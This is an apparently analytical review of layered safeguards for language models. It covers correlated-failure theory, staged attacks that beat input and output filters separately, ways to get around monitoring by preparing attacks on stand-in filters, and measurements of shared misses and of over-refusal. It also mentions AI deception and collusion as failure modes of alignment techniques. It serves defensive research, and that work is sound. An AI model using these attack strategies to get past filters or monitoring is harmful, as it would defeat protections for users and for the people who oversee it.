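Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper had warned that the result came from one small program, might not extend to others, and did not show the method to be useless. The same data also give some support for diversity. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three programs voting by majority were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were less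 reliable than the better single programs.

A developer could avoid having to establish independence by testing the whole stack, but only for fairly modest claims. By Littlewood and colleagues' figures, showing with 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. Showing that it fails no more than once in a million takes about 4.6 million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs. Test results are also good evidence only if the tests resemble what the system will receive in use, and attackers have a strong incentive to send inputs unlike those tested.

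### Requests that are hard for every layer

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee explained why programs written in complete isolation should still fail together. Their model, as Littlewood and colleagues set it out, gives each input x a difficulty θ(x), the chance that a program picked at random from all those people might write will fail on it. Two separately written programs fail independently on any particular input, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

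P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the individual failure probabilities. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So even perfectly separate work produces positively correlated failures whenever some inputs are harder than others.

The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Suppose a fifth of harmful requests are hard, and each of two layers misses 48% of the hard requests and 0.5% of the rest. Suppose also that the layers fail independently within each group. Each layer then misses 10% of all harmful requests, and both miss 0.2 × 0.48² + 0.8 × 0.005², or 4.6%, the same as with a correlation of 0.4. Failures are correlated overall, despite being independent within each group, because 96% of the requests that a layer misses are hard, so a miss by one layer is strong evidence that the other faces a hard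 request too.

The joint miss rate depends on the mix of requests, and an attacker can choose a different mix from the average one. An attacker who works out which requests are hard to catch, and sends only those, gets 23% of them past both layers.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the variance becomes a covariance:

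P(both fail) = (average of θA)(average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two layers can do better together than independent layers would if each is strong where the other is weak. If the layers in the example keep their miss rates but their hard fifths don't overlap, each still misses 10% overall, but together they miss only about 0.1%, a tenth of what independence would give. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system. They thought it more reasonable to hope for a weaker positive correlation, since different methods seldom have difficulty with exactly the same things.

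In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) applied these equations to programs that detect intruders on a network. They recommended "tailored diversity", in which each layer is especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. This requires knowing each layer's miss rate for each type of attack, because an overall average hides where a layer is weak. These rates also limit the joint miss rate, even if the layers' failures are not independent. For any type of attack, the layers together cannot miss more than the better layer misses alone. In the last example, at least one layer misses no more than 0.5% of each type, so the pair cannot miss more than 0.5% of any mix of those types. If both layers are weak on the same fifth of requests, the same method guarantees only that the pair will miss no more than 48% of those requests.

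Darapaneni and colleagues use invented numbers to show how much the protection from filters can depend on the type of attack. A user's direct attempt to override the model's instructions succeeds 40% of the time against the model alone, and 6% of the time with an input filter and an output filter. If the override is hidden in a document that the model retrieves, the input filter hardly ever catches it, because it reads only the user's message. The input filter lowers the success rate only from 80% to 76%, and the output filter then lowers it to 42%.

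### Spread and the forced-open test

In a spreading failure, a breach of one layer weakens the next, which none of these models allows for. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of harmful requests when the others are working, but each breach raises the next layer's miss rate to 50%. All three layers then miss 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%, of harmful requests, compared with 0.1% for independent layers.

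Layers with a shared weakness could produce the same 2.5%. Even a more detailed record of misses would not reveal whether the layers had such a weakness, as an example with two layers shows.

Spreading failures and shared weaknesses can produce identical test records. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 harmful requests through two layers and turns off blocking in the first, so that the second scores every request. The first layer still sends its usual warnings to the second, but it misses 100 requests. If failures spread from the first layer to the second, the second misses 50 of those 100 because it received no warning about them, and 90 of the other 900, for a total of 140. If the layers instead share a weakness, the second layer doesn't use the warnings but still misses 140 requests, including 50 that the first layer also misses.

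A forced-open test can distinguish between the explanations. Testers set the first layer to pass every request without raising an alarm, as if an attacker had beaten it each time. The second layer then scores the same 1,000 requests again.

| Out of 1,000 harmful requests | Shared weakness | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by both layers, first layer working | 50 | 50 |
| Missed by the second layer, first layer working | 140 | 140 |
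| Missed by the second layer, first layer forced open | 140 | 500 |

Each request must be worded the same way in both runs. Otherwise, a disguise that gets a request past the first layer might also fool the second, and the result would look like a failure spreading between layers. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so the developer needs several answers to each request in each run before treating a difference between the runs as real.

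Some designs prevent failures from spreading to a layer, and no test is needed to show it. A filter with fixed weights that receives only the text gives that text the same score whether or not the other layers failed, so any correlation between its misses and theirs comes from shared weakness. Where layers do affect one another, the test has to preserve every route by which a failure could spread. When a layer that rewrites the text fails, for example, the failure changes what the next layer reads, and a test that holds the next layer's input constant would hide the effect.

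The test would also miss failures that spread through people's actions. If staff relax a second filter a week after the first one fails, re-scoring the requests on the same afternoon will not detect that effect.

### The cost of searching

An attacker who can keep trying cares more about how many tries a success will take than about the miss rate on a given set of requests. Suppose each of three layers misses one try in 1,000, and the layers fail independently. Then one try in a billion beats all three, so an attacker who varies everything at random and learns only whether the whole attempt worked needs about a billion tries on average. An attacker who can beat the layers separately needs about 1,000 tries for each, or 3,000 in all. A fourth layer of the same quality would raise the average to a trillion tries for the first attacker and to 4,000 for the second.

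That reduction in attempts depends on two conditions. The more obvious one is that the attacker can tell which layer blocked a failed attempt. Partial knowledge gives a smaller reduction. If the attacker can recognise a block by the first layer but cannot distinguish the second from the third, getting past the first layer takes 1,000 tries and getting past the other two together takes a million. So a developer gains a great deal by making refusals look alike, even if one layer remains recognisable. The protection weakens if the attacker can run similar filters privately, because the attacker can then practise on each one without the developer's feedback.

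The partial solutions must also combine into one input that gets past every layer, and Alotaibi and Ahmed explain why they may not. Fluent prose may pass a filter that flags improbable text, but fluency doesn't help it pass a classifier based on meaning. Rewording a request until it looks harmless may also leave the model unable to understand it. Inputs that pass all the layers may therefore be far rarer than separate tests of each layer suggest.

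Even so, the solutions don't have to combine reliably. If only one set of partial solutions in 100 works when assembled, and the attacker starts afresh after each failure, the attack takes about 300,000 tries, still over 3,000 times fewer than blind search needs. The advantage disappears only if fewer than about three sets in a million combine, or if two layers have contradictory requirements for the input, in which case no number of tries will succeed. McKenzie and colleagues' combined attack on an AI stack shows that the solutions can combine in practice, at least for an attacker who knows which layer is blocking.

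Blind search needs far fewer tries if the layers share a weakness. Suppose a tenth of the tries that beat any one layer beat all three. Then about one try in 10,000 succeeds, without feedback or a separate solution for each layer. Researchers should therefore check how well ordinary repeated attempts do against the same stack before crediting a staged attack for a success.

Limiting the number of attempts hinders a blind attacker far more than one who beats the layers separately. If the developer suspends an account after 100 blocked attempts, the blind attacker needs about ten million accounts, while the other needs about 30. Opening 30 accounts may be inconvenient, but it is feasible. Changing the layers can help more, because the attacker's solution to the first filter may stop working if the developer retrains that filter while the attacker is still working on the third.

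Searches of both kinds will usually be shorter than these totals, because real attackers learn from near misses instead of trying at random. The calculations still show that the value of another layer depends heavily on what its refusals reveal to attackers.

### One strong layer or many weak ones

The same arithmetic affects how a developer should spend a limited budget. An attacker needs a million tries on average to beat a single layer that lets through one try in a million. Two independent layers that each let through one try in 1,000 give the same protection against blind search, but it would take 1,000 such layers to match that protection against an attacker who can beat them one at a time.

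The main reason to doubt defence in depth against an intelligent adversary is that the adversary can aim at the weakest point of each layer. A sufficiently skilled attacker can beat additional weak layers with almost no extra effort. Installing several consumer firewalls and antivirus programs does not make a company safe from a government's hackers, who may know of flaws that none of those products can detect. Adding layers also adds connections between them, which make the whole system harder to check and may contain flaws themselves.

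The simplest objection is that safety engineers do not normally treat depth as a choice between many poor barriers and one good one. They add a second barrier because even a very good one may fail, and the Swiss-cheese model does not justify weakening any slice. This design principle is right, but money and staff spent on a new layer cannot go toward strengthening an old one. Littlewood and colleagues make a similar distinction. They find that using two different programs is better than using one program twice, if the programs are of the same general quality. Choosing between two ordinary programs and one built to a higher standard is a question of cost.

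Another objection is that a row of barriers should not be called defence in depth if none of them could slow the attacker. Accepting this objection saves the term, but it also means accepting that, in practice, we learn little about protection by counting layers.

Weak layers have uses that miss rates don't measure. They can delay an attacker, raise an alarm, or cover a threat that the strong layer was never designed to meet. The first improvements to a neglected layer also tend to take less effort than the last improvements to a strong one. Above all, nobody can be sure that a strong layer is as strong as it looks. If there is a 1% chance that it has a hole an attacker can use every time, a second layer with different weaknesses may be worth more than further work on the first.

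False alarms also add up, since any single layer can block a harmless request. Ten layers that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests would together block about 9.6% if their errors were independent. A developer who will tolerate only 2% in total has to make each filter more lenient than if it were the only one.

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all fail is one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, it is 10%, ten times worse than the single technique. In the beta-factor model, the ten lose their advantage once only about a tenth of each one's failures are common to all of them.

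### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

Dung and Mai studied alignment rather than misuse by people. Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems that do not themselves cause harm. For each of seven alignment techniques, they asked which of seven conditions could make it fail. The conditions include a sudden jump in AI capability, a model that pretends to share its developers' goals, AI systems that collude with each other, and tasks whose results are as hard to judge as to produce.

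Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models. One trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from another AI, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three share five of the seven failure modes, so combining them would add little protection if any of those five occurred. Dung and Mai found that a more promising pair is AI debate, where two systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Each covers most of the other's weaknesses, but both remain vulnerable if the model generalises from its training in a dangerous way, a failure mode the analysis assigns to six of the seven techniques.

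These entries are judgements rather than measurements, and some are unsettled even within the paper. The summary table marks iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, as prone to neither deception nor collusion, but according to the discussion it may be prone to both. When two techniques share an entry, the table also doesn't show how often the condition will occur or how often both techniques would then fail. In beta-factor terms, the analysis lists possible common causes but gives no value for β.

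## Pipeline experiments: defeating the layers one at a time

An attacker who can beat layers separately should need far fewer attempts than one who has to beat them all at once. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on real safeguards by building a stack and attacking it. Most of the team were from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and some were from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also funded the work. The study came out in June 2025 and appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026.

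### Same number of layers, very different stacks

The researchers placed an input filter before Qwen3-14B, an open model whose weights anyone can download, and an output filter after it. Both filters used the same classifier. The researchers tested six classifiers in turn, all smaller than Qwen3-14B. To make sure no stack looked strong merely because it refused more requests, they ran 4,000 harmless requests through each one and set its thresholds so that it refused 15% of them, with the two filters contributing about equally.

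The researchers then tried three published attacks that were not designed with filters in mind. Without filters, the strongest attack succeeded on 99% of the requests in ClearHarm, the set of questions with no innocent use. A pair of filters built on Meta's Llama Guard 4 reduced that only to 84%, while a pair built on Google's ShieldGemma reduced it to 13% and a pair built on Gemma 2 reduced it to zero. Another attack succeeded on every request despite a pair of filters built on the classifier WildGuard. All the filter stacks had the same number of layers, so the number of layers is a very poor guide to how much protection a stack provides.

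Surprisingly, the winner was Gemma 2, a general chat model that the researchers had only instructed to judge harmfulness and shown a few examples. It beat ShieldGemma, which is the same model after Google trained it specifically for filtering.

All three ordinary attacks on the Gemma 2 stack failed on every ClearHarm request, though the strongest got 40 attempts per request and the other two got 200 and 1,000. A developer who stopped testing at this point would have reported a perfect score. If the two filters and the model had shared a weakness that ordinary variation could expose, some of those attempts should have succeeded.

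### The staged attack and its price

For the main experiment, McKenzie and colleagues assumed an attacker who can send requests only to the whole stack and never sees a filter's score, but can tell which layer blocked a failed attempt. They prepared a separate universal solution for each filter, then combined these with the strongest ordinary attack on the model in a single input. This attack succeeded on 71% of ClearHarm requests, again with 40 attempts at each.

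That figure comes from the best of four combinations. This selection is fair because an attacker can also try several combinations and keep the best. But the other three did less well, although every part had worked when the researchers developed it, which confirms that methods for defeating separate layers do not always work well together.

Preparing the attack took 507 hours on an H100, a chip that data centres use for AI, and cost about $1,000. The input filter accounted for 71 of those hours and the output filter for 436. The output filter took longer because the researchers made three times as many runs against it, and because the model had to write an answer at each step before the filter could score it. The total leaves out the considerable computing needed to find settings that worked. It includes the computing used to run the defences, which the researchers hosted themselves, whereas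 someone attacking a commercial service would pay for requests instead.

A cheaper version of the attack did not require knowing which layer had blocked a request. The researchers built a stand-in stack, with filters based on Qwen3 and much simpler instructions, prepared the solutions there, and then used them on the Gemma 2 stack. This took 15 GPU-hours, or about $30, and succeeded on 33% of the requests. That rate somewhat overstates what a real outsider could achieve. To save time, the researchers chose the most promising solutions by testing them on each of the target's filters separately, and an outsider could not do that. They argue that an outsider could instead try pairs of solutions on the full stack, though that would take more attempts.

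The staged attack also had 507 GPU-hours of preparation against this stack, while the ordinary attacks had none, so some of the gap between 0% and 71% may reflect the extra work rather than the staging. A fairer test would spend the same budget searching for one input that gets past every layer at once.

### Why this is staged defeat

In this stack, a failure in one filter could not affect how the other worked. The input filter checked the request and the output filter checked the answer. Neither received warnings from the other or kept a record of earlier attempts, and their weights and thresholds stayed fixed throughout.

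McKenzie and colleagues report filter scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for one request about chemical weapons. Under the ordinary attack, the model answered, but the input filter scored the request at 0.9998 and the output filter scored the answer at 0.996. These scores were far above the thresholds of 0.047 and 0.011, so both filters would have blocked the attack. Under the combined attack, the scores fell to 0.014 and 0.002, each below its threshold. The filters themselves had not changed, and both would still have blocked the ordinary attack.

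As in the Lanchester example, beating one layer of the defence did not weaken the others. The 71 hours the attacker spent on the input filter did not make the output filter any quicker to beat, so the total time was the sum of the times spent on each filter.

A weakness shared by both filters is harder to rule out. Both filters were Gemma 2, and its blind spots may have made the second solution easier to find, even though the researchers prepared a separate solution for each filter. Settling this would require a comparison with a stack of two unrelated filters.

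*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a small test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The attack beat the one detector it targeted, but the full stack, which included several other detectors, caught all 20 of the same inputs. This result doesn't show how the stack would perform against an attacker who also learned to beat the other detectors. The stack did worse on injections that were reworded and placed in long business documents, catching only 22 of 30.

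### What the layers still cost the attacker

The combined attack did worse than the ordinary one against the bare model because material aimed at the filters sometimes distracted the model, making its answers less useful or off the point. Such answers usually failed, since only those with the judge's highest rating counted as successes.

Without filters, the ordinary attack succeeded on 99% of requests. With filters, the best attack tried succeeded on 71%. Blocking accounted for little of that difference, because the combined attack did nearly as well against the defended model as against the undefended one. The filters helped mainly by forcing the attacker to include extra material, which spoiled some of the answers.

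The protection this interference provides may not last. McKenzie and colleagues optimised each part of the attack mostly without regard to the others, and they expect that an attack designed to limit interference would do better. Later results on deployed models are consistent with this. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best attack reduced the quality of answers by less than 5%, while some others reduced it by about a third.

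### Why it matters which layer blocked a request

When the input filter blocks a request, the attacker can't tell whether the model would have answered it or whether the output filter would have let the answer through. The attacker therefore has to defeat the layers from front to back, and needs to know when a request has passed one layer and the next is blocking it.

Suppose an attacker gets past the input filter but the model then refuses. If the model's refusal looks different from the filter's, the attacker knows that the part of the attack meant for the filter works, keeps it, and changes only the part meant for the model. If the two refusals look the same, the attacker can't tell that the first part worked, and may discard it or spend days trying to improve it.

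At the time of the study, Claude Opus 4's interface showed which component had blocked a request, and an outsider could infer this for GPT-5.

### Four repairs

McKenzie and colleagues recommend two ways to hide which layer blocked a request. The first is to make all refusals look alike, for example by having the model write the refusal when a filter has blocked something. The second is to make all refusals take the same time, because an input filter can refuse before the model starts writing. To do this, they suggest sending every request through all the layers even after one has flagged it, which means the developer pays for answers that nobody will see.

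Neither repair fits easily with streaming, where the user sees the answer as the model writes it. If an answer stops partway, the user can guess that the output filter blocked it, however the refusal is worded.

The other two repairs are meant to make practicing on a stand-in less useful. Developers should restrict access to their filters by not releasing them or closely related models as open models, and by not offering them as a separate moderation service. They should also make the filters unlike public ones by training them on private data or building them from an unreleased model.

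Apparently nobody has rerun the staged attack against a stack with these repairs, though later studies test some of the ideas behind the repairs.

### What later tests say about hiding feedback

The stand-in experiment is a rough test of hidden feedback. Success fell from 71% to 33% when the attacker could not see which layer was blocking. But the two attacks also differed in other ways, including the amount of computing and the filters the researchers used to prepare them, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to the missing information.

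A more radical idea is to hide the refusal altogether. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) proposed answering attackers with harmless text that looks like a success, and Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, analysed and tested a defence of this kind. Automated attacks rely on a judge, usually another language model, to pick out replies that seem harmful. A person can then check only a few of them. If a share η (the Greek letter eta) of the selected replies are genuine, and the attacker checks K of them, the chance of finding at least one genuine success is at most

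1 − (1 − η)^K

When half of the selected replies are genuine, an attacker who checks five has a 97% chance of finding at least one genuine reply. If misleading replies reduce the genuine share to one in 100, the chance falls to 5%, and sending more requests does not help unless the attacker also checks more replies.

Soosahabi and Namsani ran three automated attacks on two models, with 50 requests for each pairing of attack and model and Llama Guard 3 as the only filter. When the filter returned plain refusals, the attacks obtained 41 confirmed harmful answers in 300 attempts. When it returned misleading text, they obtained one. Two of the attacks usually stopped early because their judges had scored a harmless reply as a success.

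This is strong evidence that feedback matters to automated attacks, but it comes from one filter, not a stack under staged attack. The defence also works only where checking an answer is slow or expensive. That may suit weapons questions, since few people can quickly tell whether a synthesis would work. The study did not measure the effect on ordinary users. A chemistry student wrongly flagged by the filter would get a plausible but useless answer and might never know, whereas after a plain refusal the student would at least know to look elsewhere.

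Even when a system hides which layer blocked a request, the attacker still learns whether the attempt failed. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) showed that an automated attack could beat deployed filters knowing only whether they had flagged each request. However, the attack set off so many flags that a normal account would probably have been banned.

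Uniform timing has had less attention. *Mirage* (2026) applies it to a different leak. Services reuse stored work on the beginning of a prompt, so an unusually quick reply can reveal that someone else has sent the same text. *Mirage* delays the reply until it looks like one the system computed from scratch. A developer could delay an input filter's refusals in the same way, which would take less compute than running the later layers on prompts the filter has already refused. The delays would have to vary as the timing of the model's own refusals does, or the attacker could learn to recognise them.

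### What later tests say about stand-ins

Outsiders can imitate a filter even when access to it is restricted. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) trained models to imitate the filters of three commercial systems, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, using only the systems' inputs and outputs. This takes many requests, so restricting access still makes imitation harder.

Some details of a filter are also more useful to attackers than others. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a test in which language models attacked a filter with different amounts of information about it. The attackers gained most from the exact list of purposes the filter allowed. Once they knew that there was a filter, learning which model it was built on did not help them further. But being told a model's name is different from being able to practise on it for 15 GPU-hours, so this result does not show that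 developers can safely publish their filters. The attacking models also refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks, which probably made the filter look stronger than it was.

The evidence that unusual filters help is mixed. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) tested attacks on filters that examine images. Attacks tuned to one filter worked on it 75.6% to 85.9% of the time, but on other filters only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time, because the filters converted images into numbers in different ways. These attacks made filters block harmless images, whereas a misuser wants filters to allow harmful ones. Attacks for that purpose may transfer just as poorly if they are tuned to one filter's quirks.

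Text filters seem to have more in common. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports that attacks prepared on small public classifiers also fooled Llama Guard 2 in 8% to 15% of cases on a collection of hate speech. For the toxic texts alone, which are the ones that matter for misuse, the rate was 31% to 42%. On a collection of rude comments, it was only 1.8% to 3.1%, but Llama Guard 2 had recognised few of those as harmful before the attacks, so they had little to change.

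In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, attacks prepared on one filter still beat the other a third of the time, even though the filters had different instructions and used models from different companies, Qwen3 and Gemma 2. Choosing a different public model is evidently not enough to stop attacks from transferring. Whether private training data would do much better remains untested.

### Pressing on several defences at once

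Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, tested a single-message attack that targets several defences at once. It succeeded on 59.61% of requests against a small Llama model with several layers of defence, compared with 98.07% without them. Four older attacks succeeded on between 1.34% and 41.92% of requests against the same defences.

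Wang and colleagues read this as support for the Swiss-cheese model. The numbers fit that model, but they would fit a weakness shared by the layers equally well, since the study does not measure how often each layer missed on its own. Uniform refusals only slow down attackers who learn from their failures, so an attack prepared in advance that needs no feedback gets around them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also reports attacks that beat several detectors combined, and concludes that adding filters stops some unsophisticated attackers but does not solve the underlying problem.

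### Small models and no account monitoring

McKenzie and colleagues tested small open models, and commercial filters are probably larger and better trained. When they repeated the attack with three other models in the middle of the stack, it succeeded more than 30% of the time with each. The attack's success therefore probably doesn't depend on a quirk of Qwen3-14B, but all the stacks used the same Gemma 2 filters. McKenzie and colleagues also note that they tested only English requests, mostly about weapons.

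The stack also had no classifier that reads the request and the answer together. Anthropic has since developed one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes it as more robust than separate filters but requiring 50% more compute. Such a classifier might catch a combined attack whose parts look harmless separately, or the attacker might find a way around it too.

The most important safeguard missing from the experiments is account monitoring. Based on the settings the study lists, preparing the 71% attack took more than ten million test requests, and no account in the experiment could be suspended. When the researchers tried similar methods on Claude Opus 4, they expected that Anthropic would have banned their account had it not approved the work. Monitoring would be much less effective against the attack prepared on a stand-in, because only the finished attack was sent to the target,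 with at most 40 attempts per question. An attacker facing good monitoring would therefore have reason to prepare the attack on a stand-in, where the developer can't see it, and accept the lower success rate.

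## Measurements of joint failure: do safeguards miss the same attacks?

The staged attack by McKenzie and colleagues beat two filters that used the same underlying model, so it could not show how often different kinds of safeguard miss the same attack. Two studies from 2026 measured this by testing several safeguards on harmful inputs and counting how many misses the safeguards shared. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven chatbot safeguards against an attacker who adapted to each one. Yang tested five safeguards for AI agents, which act through software tools, on a fixed set of actions with no adaptive attacker.

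### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed put their safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 that is fairly easy to jailbreak. They wanted a weak model because the misses of two layers can be compared only if both layers miss some attacks. They then repeated the work on Llama 2, an equally small model that refuses much more readily.

Two of the seven layers are text filters. A likelihood filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, and a character filter flags odd-looking strings without using a model. A guard model, a separate classifier, checks both the prompt and the answer against a safety policy. Two probes, very simple classifiers, read the target model's internal activity as it processes the prompt, one early in the network and one about halfway through.

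The other two layers change how the model answers. A refusal-priming prompt is a standing instruction that makes refusals more likely. An aggregator makes four copies of the user's prompt, scrambles a few characters in each and collects an answer to every copy. It then checks whether most of the answers complied or refused, and returns one from the majority.

The main attack was an automated search that recombined fluent English prompts and kept the most promising ones. It tried about 720 candidates for each of 100 harmful requests and took account of the layer under attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it against the bare model and against each layer, three times each, with different random starts.

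The measurements address three questions that earlier work had treated as one. The first is whether the same requests get past every layer when the attacker can reword them for each one. The second is whether the same prompts get past every layer when all layers receive the same wording. The third is how often an attack on the assembled stack succeeds.

| Safeguard on Vicuna-7B | Success of the main attack | Success of a second attack | Harmless requests refused |
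|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Character filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Most of the layers did almost nothing against the main attack. The aggregator helped a little, and only the guard model made a large difference.

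### The same requests, reworded for each layer

For each pair of layers, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared which requests the main attack succeeded on. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 among the 15 pairs without the guard model. On their own, those correlations would suggest that very different safeguards share large weaknesses.

But the attack's results are correlated even with no safeguard present. Runs against the bare model each succeeded on about 74 of the 100 requests, and the correlation between two runs' successes averaged 0.620. Any two layers that blocked nothing would show about the same correlation. Five of the 15 pairs of safeguards exceeded this baseline, by at most 0.026. The baseline varied by 0.094 depending on which two runs were compared, and the uncertainty on each pair was larger still. So no pair of safeguards had failures that were detectably more correlated than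 the successes of two runs against the bare model.

The layers were still not independent, since their correlations were far from zero and averaged 0.585 across the 15 pairs. Most of the correlation came from the requests, because attacks extract some kinds of harmful information from Vicuna much more easily than others. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each request's difficulty by how often the attack succeeded on Vicuna without safeguards. When they held difficulty constant, the average correlation fell to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of it. Eckhardt and Lee had predicted the same effect for separately written programs.

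The pairs that include the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11. The guard model missed too few requests for these low correlations to show that it misses different requests than the other safeguards do.

Grading was another source of error. The language model grading the answers sometimes refused, mostly when the attack had worked. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 points for most layers, so a second model graded these answers, and one author checked 618 answers by hand. With the human labels, no pair without the guard model exceeded the baseline. Relying on a single annotator who is also an author gives weak protection against bias, but both sets of labels gave the same result.

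The comparison was unreliable on Llama 2. The attack succeeded on only about 15 requests in 100, so a few chance successes could change a correlation substantially. The three baseline figures were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. The first came from the first two runs, and if Alotaibi and Ahmed had stopped after those runs, they would have reported that no pair exceeded the baseline. This problem limits the whole method, because it works best on safeguards that fail often, and developers have the least reason to deploy those.

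### The same prompt in front of every layer

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested 800 finished prompts against every layer to reproduce what happens in a deployed stack. The search against each layer produced 100 of these prompts, and the search against the bare model produced another 100.

Neither the likelihood filter nor the early probe blocked any of the 800 prompts. The character filter blocked 7, the middle probe 30, and the guard model 786. The likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of exactly 1, but two switched-off filters would have the same correlation, so it alone doesn't show that these unrelated mechanisms share a severe weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend also running the same prompts through the bare model to expose layers that change nothing.

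The prompts also worked about equally well against layers they had not been optimised for. Excluding the guard model, they succeeded 72% of the time against their own layer and 70% of the time against the others. These figures are weaker evidence that attacks transfer between defences than researchers would usually take them to be, because four of the layers gave the search almost nothing to adapt to.

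A layer that does nothing against one attack may work very well against another. The likelihood filter stopped every prompt from an older style of attack that adds a fixed string of gibberish, but none of the fluent prompts. The middle probe caught 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form and none after the attack had reworded them. According to *Content Safety Filters*, nearly every jailbreak technique tested could be detected by at least one safety filter, though not necessarily the same one each time. This is encouraging for a developer who knows which attack is coming, but it does not measure how often a given set of filters will all miss the same prompt, or how many harmless requests the full set would block.

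Counting blocked prompts can also overstate how much a layer helps. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but prevented very little harm, because nearly all of those 514 would have failed against the bare model. The character filter blocked only 295, but many of those would have worked against the bare model.

### What gets through the assembled stack

A developer might estimate how many requests would get through a whole stack without attacking it, by counting the requests that got past every layer when each was tested alone. For the six layers other than the guard model, this method predicted that 47% would get through. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six layers together, 57% did. The best single layer, the aggregator, let through 65%, so stacking improved on it by 7.4 points instead of the predicted 17.4.

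The four assembled pairs did worse. None let through fewer requests than its stronger member did alone, so the second layer added cost but no measurable protection. On Llama 2, the six-layer stack let through 6.3% of requests, compared with the predicted 1.3%. That was slightly more than the 5.3% its best member let through.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these shortfalls to interactions between the layers. Spread would make a stack do worse than separate tests predict, but the same shortfall appeared in pairs whose members cannot affect each other. The two probes read the same prompt and exchange no information, yet together they let through 75% of requests rather than the predicted 67%. The two text filters let through 72% rather than the predicted 65%.

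Chance in the search is enough to explain gaps of that size. A search sometimes fails on a request where a luckier start would have succeeded, and the prediction counts a request only if every separate search succeeded. Suppose two layers did nothing, the search against each succeeded on 74% of requests, and the correlation between their results was 0.62. Both searches would succeed on about 67% of requests, which is what the method would predict for the pair. But an attack on the pair would be another attack on the bare model, so it would succeed on 74%. That 7-point gap would arise without any safeguards, and the gaps for the four real pairs were 7 to 9 points. The prediction for six layers requires six separate searches to succeed, so it should be further off, and chance alone may explain the observed gap of 10 points.

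An earlier version of the study found a gap in the opposite direction. Separate tests of the same six kinds of layer predicted that 19% of requests would get through, but none did when the assembled stack was attacked, because the search never found a prompt that all six layers accepted. That version used a much stricter character filter and ran each search only once. Separate tests can therefore make a stack look stronger or weaker than it is, depending on how hard it is to satisfy all the layers at once and how well the attacker searches.

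Neither version shows that one layer's failure weakened another. The results are consistent with an attacker who searches for attacks against the whole stack and needs only one search to succeed.

### One strong layer, until the attack changes

Adding the guard model reduced the stack's attack success rate from 57% to 2.3%. The guard model alone let through 3%, so the other six layers produced no measurable gain over it. An experiment of this size could hardly have detected a gain, because only about three requests in 100 were left to stop.

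The second attack changed the ranking. It used another language model to rewrite each request based on the target's replies, and tried only about 24 candidates per request instead of 720. It succeeded on 22% of requests against the bare model and 19% against the guard model, a difference that could easily be chance. The guard model had stopped nearly all of the main attack, but it stopped almost none of the second attack's attempts that would otherwise have worked. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the main attack surrounded a request with sentences that the guard model detected as a jailbreak, whereas the second attack rewrote the request itself to look harmless.

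The refusal-priming prompt, by contrast, had no effect on the main attack but cut the second attack's success rate from 22% to 7%. A developer who chose layers by testing only the main attack would have kept the guard model and discarded the refusal-priming prompt, the layer that worked best against the second attack.

The layers had complementary strengths against different kinds of attack, which is the study's strongest argument for keeping several of them. The pairwise correlations did not show this, and a test with only one kind of attack could not have. The results for the full stack come from the main attack, so they don't show whether it would have held against the second. An attacker could also try both methods, or combine them.

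### What the layers cost ordinary users

Alotaibi and Ahmed also sent 100 harmless requests on subjects close to the harmful ones. The bare model refused 8. When they tested the layers separately, at least one layer led to a refusal on 60. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single layer had led the model to refuse. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the stack refused 398.

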